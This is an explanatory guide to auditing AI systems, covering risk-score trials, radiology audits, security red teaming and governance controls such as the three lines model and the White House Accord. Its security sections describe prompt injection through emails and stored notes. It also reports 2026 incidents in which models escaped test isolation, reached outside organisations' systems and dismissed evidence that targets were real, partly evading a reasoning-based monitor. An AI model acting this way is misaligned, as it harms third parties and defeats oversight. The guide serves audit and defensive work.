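A before-and-after comparison can mislead an auditor who doesn't know what else changed. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports that the share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20% after the tool came into use. The share also fell among abuse referrals, by 18.4%, although the tool plays no part in the decision to investigate them, so other changes in policy probably explain most of the drop. Product staff and managers can supply the dates of such changes.

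The county has updated the model several times since 2016, beginning with a new version in November 2018. The database fault and the exact figures in the ACLU's audit no longer apply. But in 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues still described a tool that shows screeners only the highest score in the household.

### Similar scores in different workplaces

Recent field trials show how much a risk score's effect can depend on how staff work with it. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in another Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the latest referrals. One member looked up records while another took notes, and all had to agree on whether to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could also look up a risk score after hearing the report of the call.

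Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Yet the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the score, which summarises a family's history, left them more time to discuss what had changed at home. The score gave the workers information they lacked about that history, and they could consider it alongside the new allegation, which they had just heard read aloud and which was not in the model's data.

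The evidence for the overall benefit is modest. A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046, just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. All the teams worked the same way, with or without scores, so the trial can't show whether a screener working alone would have done as well. Grimon and Mills suggest the group discussion as one possible reason for the benefit.

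They also noticed that the workers apparently discussed only the score, although the screen also displayed the probability of removal. An auditor could learn this by sitting in on a meeting. A score of 15 out of 20 sounds alarming but meant a 14% chance of removal, while a score of 20 meant 48%. The workers knew that the scale was uneven, but a new colleague might not.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another randomised trial, which tested a risk score on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors received the score alongside the case records. They placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, and reports of maltreatment fell afterwards. The Colorado teams had achieved their benefit without intervening more often in high-scoring cases. The counties differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to workflow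 alone, but a deployer can't assume that a tool will change decisions in its own offices as it did elsewhere.

The software around a model sometimes determines whether an operator sees the model's score. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large US county where a technical constraint in the case-management system had this effect. Product staff are the most likely to know about such a gap.

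### Reading failed cases together

Davis and colleagues take their example of a radiologist and a data scientist reading failed cases together from Mahajan and colleagues (2020). With a tool that detects bleeding in the brain, the radiologist might notice that most missed bleeds are thin ones along the skull, and say which of those patients needed urgent treatment. The data scientist can then check how many scans in the training data show bleeds of this kind.

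The radiologist and the data scientist can correct each other. Suppose 8 of the 20 bleeds that the tool missed were on scans from one scanner. The radiologist may suspect the scanner until the data scientist finds that it produced 40% of all the scans, the same as its share of the misses. The pair therefore also needs to look at cases that the tool got right.

*Radiologists in the loop*, a paper on radiologists' roles in developing AI, adds that they can test the tool on complex cases and specify its limits. A joint reading might therefore lead to a rule against using the tool on patients who have just had brain surgery.

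A radiologist who sees the tool's answer first may be inclined to agree with it. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, 30 radiologists checked a British company's use of software that detects bleeding in the brain. They looked at the original scan before seeing the earlier report and the software's marked image, and none of them checked their own reports. But only one radiologist checked each patient's scan, so the audit couldn't measure how often two radiologists would have disagreed.

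If there are thousands of failures, the pair can read only a sample. Davis and colleagues describe the practice but don't measure how many more faults a pair finds than either person alone. Joint reading is also harder to use when nobody can be sure which cases failed. A scan can be read again to check the result, but a child the county never investigated is unlikely to enter foster care, so a low score for that child looks correct in the data even if it was wrong. The ACLU team warn about this kind of feedback loop. Reading the files of children who were reported again after a low score would catch some of these mistakes.

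### The vendor's part in an audit

A joint reading may reveal a pattern of failures that only the vendor can explain. *To buy or not to buy*, a set of guidelines for buyers of radiology AI, says vendors should disclose how their software processes images, how it handles differences between machines, and what type of neural network it uses. With this information, an auditor can predict some failures and look for them.

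Vendors have trade secrets to protect and products to sell. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, researchers gave scans to three vendors and collected the outputs. Two of the vendors asked to remain anonymous, so a hospital that already uses one of their products can't tell which results apply to that product. In *Validation pipeline for machine learning algorithm assessment for multiple vendors*, researchers ran three vendors' products on a hospital's own scans, inside the hospital's firewall. The vendors did not have to reveal how their software worked, and the scans never left the hospital. This arrangement is better for an audit because the vendor doesn't run the test, but it shows only how often the software fails. The auditor still needs the vendor's help to find out why it fails, and the buyer should secure that help in the contract.

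Public bodies differ in what they let outsiders see. Allegheny County gave the ACLU team the weights of several versions of its model. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, an agreement with the tool's designers keeps secret which of several hundred possible factors the model uses. An auditor there could test the scores but would need permission to check whether the inputs include a probation record.

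### Where these accounts go wrong

Product staff have launch targets and usually choose how their own success is measured. The ACLU team found that Allegheny's tool often looked best when the team used the county's own method of measurement. Such a choice need not be dishonest, since a developer who trains a model on data about individual children will naturally test it on the same kind of data. Auditors can correct for this by collecting raw usage data and complaints rather than a summary, and by measuring the output in the form that operators receive.

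Operators may fear blame, and a dispatcher who expects a reprimand for the paper list will hide it from the auditor. Before the first interview, the auditor and the dispatcher's managers should agree that the audit is about the process and that nobody will use it to discipline staff. Logs are useful even without names. Rittenhouse and colleagues had only a code for each screener but could still show that racial gaps varied less between screeners after the tool was introduced. Operators can also be mistaken about their own reasons, so the auditor should compare what they remember with what they did.

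Domain experts disagree, sometimes about facts and sometimes about which mistake is worse. One experienced social worker may consider an unnecessary investigation a minor harm compared with the safety gained, while another may have seen the damage one does to a family. Several experts should judge the same cases separately before they discuss them, and the auditor should report how often they agreed. If two radiologists disagree on one scan in ten, a tool's measured accuracy depends partly on whose reading the auditor treats as correct.

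## Security specialists: how the whole system can be attacked

Product staff, operators and domain experts know how people normally use a system, while a security specialist looks for ways someone could deliberately misuse it. For the housing association's repair service, that could be a tenant who words every message as an emergency, a former employee whose password still works, or a burglar who wants to know which flats are empty.

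### Threat analysis, testing and retesting

The specialist starts with a threat analysis, which lists what is worth protecting, who might attack it and how. Suppose the association has extended the service so that the model can read a tenant's record and book the repair. The tenant's phone number, front door code and dates away are all in the record and need protecting. So does the service itself, which tenants need most on a freezing night.

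According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's AI red team describes each attack by the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. The team starts from the impact and works backwards. For the association, one possible impact is a burglary. The burglar needs a door code and a date, and could get both without using the model, from a dispatcher's account, a stolen backup or a plumber's phone. The burglar could also get them by sending a message that tricks the model into revealing another tenant's record.

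Next, the specialist checks what each part of the system is allowed to do. Booking a repair requires the address and the calendar but not the door code. Removing the model's access to the code limits the damage an attacker can do by tricking the model, even if nobody knows how to prevent such tricks entirely. The specialist also checks whether the booking tool can cancel other tenants' repairs, and who can read the database, the backups and any copies the vendor keeps. Excessive access seems to be common. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites a survey by the company SailPoint in which 39% of respondents said that AI agents had accessed systems without authorisation.

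Logs should show which records the model opened and what it did with them, and somebody has to read the logs. The logs also contain tenants' messages, so they need protection too.

Before testing, the specialist and the association agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may and may not attack and how they will report what they find. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI testers adopt these rules from cybersecurity, along with legal protection for people who test in good faith. The specialist would attack a copy of the repair service with invented tenants, so that a successful attack doesn't expose anyone's real door code.

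The specialist then rates each flaw by how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. A flaw that reveals door codes would come before one that lets a tenant jump the queue, even if the second is easier to exploit. After the repair, the specialist repeats the attack and tries variations, because a repair may block one wording of a message and let a similar one through. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, and warn that a repair can create new risks. At Microsoft, the red team only finds the flaws, and the product teams must fix them. An auditor should therefore check that every flaw on the list has an owner who can change the product.

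### How this differs from a robustness test

In a robustness test, a machine-learning researcher varies the inputs to the model and measures how the outputs change. The researcher might take a thousand tenants' messages, add spelling mistakes or misleading phrases, and count how many labels change. Some tests use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause a mistake. According to *AVISE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI security, such examples can make an image model misclassify an object with high confidence. A robustness test can reveal a weakness that a security specialist would miss, but it doesn't check whether someone could get into the system with the former employee's password.

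A high success rate also offers less protection against an attacker, who can keep trying. Suppose the model resists a certain trick 99% of the time and an attacker tries it 200 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, since many may fail for the same reason, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. The specialist would want to know whether anyone at the association would notice the first twenty attempts.

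Attackers also tend to choose easier methods than researchers do. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a phishing detector. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping an image or stretching a logo, whereas much of the research is on attacks that require detailed calculations on the model.

### The gap between two kinds of security risk

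Traditional information security aims to keep information secret and correct, and to keep the system running. An AI system gives thieves more to steal, including the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Thieves can take these by ordinary means, such as using a stolen password or exploiting a badly configured server.

Other risks are specific to AI. An attacker can poison the training data by planting examples that teach the model something false. They can also hide instructions in content that the model reads, which is called prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises emails. Without breaking into a server, a scammer can send an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant include a malicious link when the user asks for a summary.

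The two kinds of risk often need different remedies. Sinha and colleagues note that programmers can often repair an ordinary flaw with a small change to the code, while many of the best-known AI flaws had no known fix in 2025. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore advise product teams to assume that a model that reads untrusted text may output anything, including any private information it has been given. The rest of the system then has to provide the protection.

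An attack can go untested when two teams each assume that the other is covering it. Suppose the association's IT security team checks the web form, the logins and the database, and regards the model as the vendor's responsibility. The vendor's researchers test the model on deceptive messages, and assume that the association controls what else the model can read. The service saves every message as a note in the tenant's record. Months later, the model reads an old note while handling a new request and follows an instruction that somebody hid there. Both teams could truthfully report that their part had passed, because the IT team had checked that the database stored notes correctly and the researchers had tested only new messages.

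Published research shows a similar division. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the system or exploiting an ordinary software flaw. The division may partly reflect how the reviewers sorted the papers, and teams may do more than they publish.

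Interviews suggest how the gap arises. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), many security analysts expected common machine-learning libraries to be secure already, and one respondent expected the company that supplied the model to handle security. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews with 72 participants, which found that machine-learning practitioners knew little about security threats because they prioritised making the product work. Awareness has probably grown since these interviews, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment.

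Some researchers prefer to keep AI and cybersecurity apart, with separate centres for reporting AI flaws. They fear that cybersecurity procedures would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether the flaw is in the AI or the software. That is a good reason to plan the tests together, though not necessarily to merge the teams. Separate specialists can work well if somebody assigns every route in the threat analysis to a named tester, including routes that pass from a stored note into the model.

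### Red teaming the model and red teaming the system

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI companies have narrowed the purpose of red teaming. The practice goes back to Prussian war games in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Armies and intelligence agencies later used red teams to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. Red teams at AI companies mostly look for flaws in existing models, when it is too late to question whether to build them.

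Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at two levels. At the micro level, testers look for the model's limits and for unexpected or harmful behaviour. At the macro level, they examine the whole system across seven stages of its life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. For the repair service, they might ask at inception whether the association needs a model at all, and at the design stage how tenants could manipulate the labels. During maintenance they would check whether anyone would notice if the system gradually got worse, and at retirement who deletes the tenants' messages.

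Testers at different levels should also share their findings. If those testing the model discover that it follows instructions in stored notes, those testing the system need to find every place where an outsider can write such a note.

Few people could do all of this alone, so Majumdar and colleagues want teams drawn from several functions. Engineers would examine the model, policy experts would look for conflicts with regulation, and domain experts would judge the practical consequences. Managers, lawyers and risk staff could also take part, since much of the work is questioning assumptions. They cite research that found most employees who act as red teamers have limited expertise in language, culture, history, law or ethics.

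The paper offers an argument but doesn't test whether such teams find more flaws. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their plan requires organisational changes and tools that don't yet exist, and that methods from cybersecurity may not suit systems whose outputs vary by chance. They also define red teaming so broadly that it covers much of an ordinary audit. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, which looks like safety but protects nobody. The two levels still help an auditor decide what to attack.

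### An ordinary software flaw at Microsoft

Microsoft's red team has tested both models and complete applications. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 generative AI products. The team, set up in 2018, at first concentrated on traditional security flaws and attacks against older kinds of model. It later began to test for harmful content too.

One of the products was an application that used generative AI to process videos. It relied on an outdated version of a common video-processing component, which had a well-known type of flaw. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video and possibly reached restricted internal resources. Better training of the model would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in the component. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network so that any further flaw would do less damage.

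Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe research in which an eavesdropper could infer the content of encrypted GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot replies from the length of the pieces sent over the network. That flaw, too, was outside the model, and the remedy was to send the data more safely. These examples can't show how common such flaws are, and Microsoft chose which of its own cases to publish.

### The test environment is part of the system

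In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Companies run these tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, so they often switch off safeguards that protect the public version.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner. The earliest incident dated from April, but neither company noticed the open connection until the review in July. Two of the affected organisations had not detected anything either. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed.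 A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Meta also attributed its incident to an error by a testing partner, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). WUWM (2026), a public radio station, reported that Meta would not give more details about what its model had done, so outsiders can learn little from the case.

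At OpenAI, the models got past controls meant to isolate them, partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen warning signs in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant those signs were. Staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the day the rebuild was complete, models had regained internet access. If specialists had checked whether a model could still get out of the repaired environment before the tests resumed, they might have found the remaining routes.

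An audit should cover the test environment too, because it has its own network, accounts and suppliers, and may contain a more dangerous version of the model than any customer can use. OpenAI had not applied its production safeguards to the tests in question, nor the monitoring it used for much of its other work. Anthropic's staff had spent months strengthening the company's security, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Those tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic and its partner had left the same kind of gap as the two teams at the housing association.

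A security specialist should examine the test environment before anyone runs a model in it, even if the auditor supplied the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, tell the model what is off limits, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the test as it runs. OpenAI has set clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord, under which companies should ensure that their models don't access systems in unintended ways.

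Cutting off internet access during tests solves only part of the problem, because testers may have good reasons to allow it. According to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), AI companies and security firms are reconsidering how they run these tests, and Anthropic notes that a test without internet access may be less realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave seven models internet access in its own tests. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond the tests' limits, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, but found no evidence of real-world harm.

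Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models. After further study, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of behaviour this serious. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. A security specialist could have found the open connection, but people who study model behaviour had to investigate why the model carried on.

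### Harm without an attacker

Brundage and colleagues divide the risks of the most capable AI systems into four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, breaches of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Security specialists know most about misuse and breaches, which usually involve an adversary. A threat analysis based only on who might attack the repair service would miss the nine-day wait of the tenants who reported heating failures in Polish, because no attack caused it.

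A security measure could even make it worse. Suppose the specialist installs a filter that rejects messages with unusual characters. The filter blocks some attempts to trick the model, but it also blocks some messages in Polish. The dispatcher would see fewer suspicious messages and might think the filter was a success.

Information can also leak without an attacker. ITPro reports that an engineer at Meta exposed user data after trusting an AI agent's advice. A specialist who tests only against intruders could miss this risk, which depends on how much staff trust the agent and whether anybody checks its advice before following it.

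Microsoft's red team tries to correct for this by also playing ordinary users. In one operation, the testers played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would respond. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidance for such tests. In another operation, testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss, without stating their gender. They ran each request 50 times and labelled the gender of each person by hand.

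Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a system to show harmful content to an innocent user than to someone who worked hard to obtain it. Yet they observe that most AI safety research assumes the user is an adversary. Harm to ordinary users is also harder to rate than a security flaw. Testers can usually reproduce a flaw and agree on its severity, but a chatbot may give a hurtful reply only occasionally, and people may disagree about how hurtful it is. Ordinary users can do some of this testing themselves. For the repair service, a tenant who has spent a week without heating can help the specialist judge how much harm a delay does, even when no attacker caused it.

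## Governance staff and decisionmakers: whether safeguards work and who acts

Governance staff know how to find out whether a safeguard works in practice. Unlike a security specialist, they usually start with a rule the organisation has set for itself, then check whether people follow it and whether following it helps. Decisionmakers have the authority to act on the findings.

### Testing a control

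Suppose the housing association now lets the model refuse some requests, because tenants have to pay for things like lost keys themselves. The model sometimes mistakes a broken lock for a lost key, so the association requires a human to review every refusal. An internal auditor wants to know whether this rule protects tenants.

The auditor first reads the policy and asks what it is for, who is responsible for it and what its words mean. "Refusal" may leave out some tenants who get no repair. For example, if the model asks a tenant for a photo and closes the request when none arrives, the software doesn't record a refusal. "Review" could mean reading the tenant's message or just ticking a box. The auditor needs to settle these meanings before looking at any cases, or the repair team could later choose whichever meaning gives the better result.

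Next, the auditor checks the design of the control, which means asking whether the review would catch a mistake if everyone did as they should. To find out, the auditor follows one refusal from the tenant's message to the letter that turns it down. In this case the reviewer's screen shows the model's reason, "lost key", but not the tenant's own words, "the key turns but the door won't open", so nobody could spot the mistake from it. The reviewer also has too little time. The model refuses 600 requests a month, or about 30 per working day, and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing them all properly would take three hours a day, but the reviewer has only one.

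The association improves the screen and gives the reviewer more time. Three months later, the auditor uses a random sample of refusals to test whether the control has operated. The sample has to come from the model's log, because the reviewer's records leave out any refusal that nobody reviewed. For each refusal, the auditor checks who reviewed it and whether they did so before the letter went out.

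The sample also has to be large enough to find refusals that nobody reviewed. If 5% of refusals go out without a review, a random sample of 25 has about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of containing none of them. For a sample of 60, the chance is just under 5% (0.95⁶⁰).

A time stamp proves only that somebody clicked. To judge the quality of the reviews, the auditor can ask a second person who knows the tenancy rules to decide the same 60 cases without seeing the first decisions. With the manager's agreement, the auditor can also slip a few invented, clearly wrong refusals into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

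Three of the 60 sampled refusals had no review. All three date from a week in August when the reviewer was on leave and the software sent the letters automatically after 48 hours. Now that the cause is clear, the auditor can examine all 140 or so refusals from that week instead of estimating from the sample. The auditor also asks whether anyone noticed the failure, contacted the tenants or arranged cover for the reviewer's next holiday.

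Controls can fail unnoticed for much longer than a week. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter that screens for dangerous content. The company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who checked only whether the filter existed would have missed the gap.

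A control may pass every test and still not prevent harm. For example, the reviewer may correctly confirm that an 84-year-old tenant has to pay for a lost key, but the tenant is still locked out in January. Control testing only shows whether the association does what it decided to do, and governance staff are not always the best people to notice that the decision was bad.

### Three lines of responsibility

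Banks and many other companies divide this kind of work using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line is the people who run an activity and so manage its risks. The second line includes risk managers and compliance officers, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, examines the work of the other two and reports to the board.

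At the housing association, the repair manager makes sure that someone reviews the refusals. The risk officer wrote the rule, looks at the figures every month and complains when the queue grows. The internal auditor takes the sample of 60, because the risk officer would be checking their own rule.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the three lines of defense model to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams are the first line, because their choices create the risks. Teams such as legal and compliance oversee them, and internal audit checks whether the whole arrangement works. Schuett expects the model to reveal risks that nobody is covering, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee managers. He gives reasons for these expectations but did not test them in a company.

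The model divides up responsibility but doesn't supply expertise. An internal auditor who can sample refusals may not know how to test a filter for questions about biological weapons. Staff in each line may also take less care because the other lines exist. The third line's strength depends on its position in the company. Diakopoulos argues that an internal audit's value for accountability depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it. An auditor has little of either if the repair manager controls the auditor's budget.

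### The AstraZeneca audit

Researchers have seldom watched a company go through an AI audit. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent one in late 2021. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated the audit, and an unnamed professional services firm carried it out.

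The criteria came from ethics principles that AstraZeneca published in November 2020, such as the principle that humans should oversee its AI systems. The auditors examined how the company as a whole governed AI, then looked at particular projects in depth. They assessed whether the company's processes were sound and complete, and whether its units followed them. These checks are close to testing the design and operation of a control. But the auditors did not test any AI system, so a project with a faulty model could have passed if its team had followed the process.

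AstraZeneca first had to decide what the principles applied to. Internal audit staff worried that a narrow definition of AI would leave risks unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years. One manager insisted that the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with standard statistics. The company settled the matter with a list of examples, which excluded an ordinary statistical test in data analysis but included an automated test that assigns patients to groups in a clinical trial.

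The list helped managers, but it didn't give the auditors an inventory of the company's AI systems, and the auditors depended on the business to choose the projects for the in-depth audits. The equivalent at the housing association would be letting the repair team choose the 60 refusals. A unit with a neglected project would have little reason to put it forward, so the results can't show how well AstraZeneca ran its AI projects in general.

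The business units also understood risk differently. Many research staff worked with patients or patient data and associated risk with harm to patients, while commercial staff associated it with money and contracts. AstraZeneca spent more than six months writing its principles and another year spreading them through the company. During the audit, some parts of the company still had not heard of the document that explained how to comply. Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main difficulties were general corporate governance problems, such as agreeing on common standards and measuring actual outcomes.

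Outside vendors make such an audit harder. AstraZeneca's researchers often built their own AI systems, but its sales staff typically relied on analytics software. The company also worked with outside partners, who could offer health data and knowledge of local markets. An auditor can check whether a sales team followed AstraZeneca's rules for buying software. To judge whether the vendor tested the software properly, an auditor would have to examine the vendor's controls, and AstraZeneca's internal auditors have no authority over the vendor's staff.

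The researchers had ties to AstraZeneca. The company funded Mökander's studentship, which helped them gain access, although they state that the research was independent. A companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), covers two years, and three of its authors worked in the AstraZeneca office that helped shape the programme. The case study is good evidence of what makes such an audit difficult, but it doesn't show whether the audit made any patient safer.

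### From a finding to a decision

The housing association's auditor has now found that for a week in August, tenants received refusals that no human had reviewed. The repair manager sees the finding first and can correct mistakes, for instance if the missing reviews are in another database. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to do this, with safeguards to prevent them from influencing the conclusions. The finding then goes to the director of housing, and the board gets a copy so the director can't hide it.

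The director could stop the model from refusing anything, hold every refusal letter until somebody has reviewed it, or leave things as they are. More letters may go out while the director decides, so somebody needs the authority to pause refusals the same day. The control failed because one employee was on holiday, so the association should name in advance both a person with this authority and a deputy who can act when that person is away.

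Even if the director holds the letters and trains a second reviewer, some tenants will still receive wrong refusals. The auditor's tests suggest that 4% of the model's refusals are wrong and that a reviewer misses one in five of those. With 7,200 refusals a year, about 58 tenants (7,200 × 0.04 × 0.2) would have to pay for a repair that the association owes them.

If the director considers this acceptable, the director should record the decision in a signed note, which makes it hard for anyone to claim later that nobody knew. The note should give the figure of 58 tenants, the reasons for accepting it, an expiry date and the changes that would reopen the question, such as a new version of the model. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold, and the same should apply to an accepted risk. The tenants have not agreed to anything,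 and in some settings the law limits what a director may accept on their behalf.

Someone other than whoever managed the repair should check it. A new software setting shows only that the control's design has changed. To test whether the control now works in practice, the auditor waits for the reviewer's next holiday and takes a new sample of refusals from that period. If all 60 refusals in the sample were reviewed, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the period's refusals were not.

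An audit can go wrong if decisionmakers only receive the report. The director may decide in September to extend the service to another 4,000 homes, before the report arrives in October. Or the director may read "three exceptions in a sample of 60, medium severity" and file it without realising that people were locked out of their homes. An auditor who had talked to the director at the start would have known about the September decision and could have described the finding by its effect on tenants.

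Even a clear warning can be ignored. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's own account, described earlier, was that leaders handling a related incident did not know how significant the warning signs were. A better explanation can help leaders who don't understand a warning, but executives who understand it and dismiss it are a different problem. Requiring a named executive to answer each serious warning in writing, with a copy to the board, would at least make the dismissal visible.

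Letting decisionmakers control the audit's scope also carries risks. The director could leave out refusals, choose a month when nobody was on leave, or limit the criteria to whether the letters quote the right clause of the tenancy agreement. A director could do this honestly, for example because they think refusals are too new to audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria and adjust the scope when problems emerge. A reasonable division of labour is for the director to tell the auditor which decisions are coming up and when, and for the auditor to decide what evidence those decisions require. If the director asks for something to be left out, the report should mention it.

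### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the six companies publicly committed to divide these jobs among separate groups. The Accord applies to companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. Mascellino describes its four layers, which resemble the three lines model with an outside auditor added.

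| Layer | Task | Closest part of the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | First line, with some second-line work |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems found | Second line or internal audit, depending on whom the team answers to |
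| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | None, because the auditor is outside the company |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and ensure that somebody fixes the problems | The board, to which internal audit reports |

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the internal checking team should be "empowered". A team that can only send reminders won't get many problems fixed. The board committee can receive the team's findings and has authority over the executives. But a committee that meets every few months can't pause a model at short notice, so a company also needs someone on duty who can.

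The Accord is voluntary, but it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) criticises the Accord because it does not define who is qualified to assess the controls or what makes an assessor independent. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped to design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Customers might then take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

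Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out, so Desai's support for accreditation calls for caution. Readers can more easily check that the definitions are missing, because the Accord is only about a page long.

Desai also argues that the work needs two kinds of expertise, because neither qualifies someone to assess everything. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. The accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC have begun to offer both together, combining an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

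### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside evaluator can find out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across the board without anyone knowing. For several other kinds of misalignment, it argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

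Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions.

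The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

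A board committee that heard only that METR agreed with the rating would miss the most important part, which is why the risk is low. If it is low because the models can't do enough damage, a more capable model could raise it even with the same safeguards. The committee would then have good reason to ask for better monitoring before the next model arrives.

The housing association's auditor could sample refusals and look for the reviews, but Jurkovic and colleagues could not sample the models' activity to check whether the monitoring had caught what it should. They could read Anthropic's description of its safeguards, judge the design and learn about the failures the company had written down. An outsider with this kind of access can show that a company's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence, or that the public version gives too favourable an impression, but must largely trust the company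 on whether a control operated.

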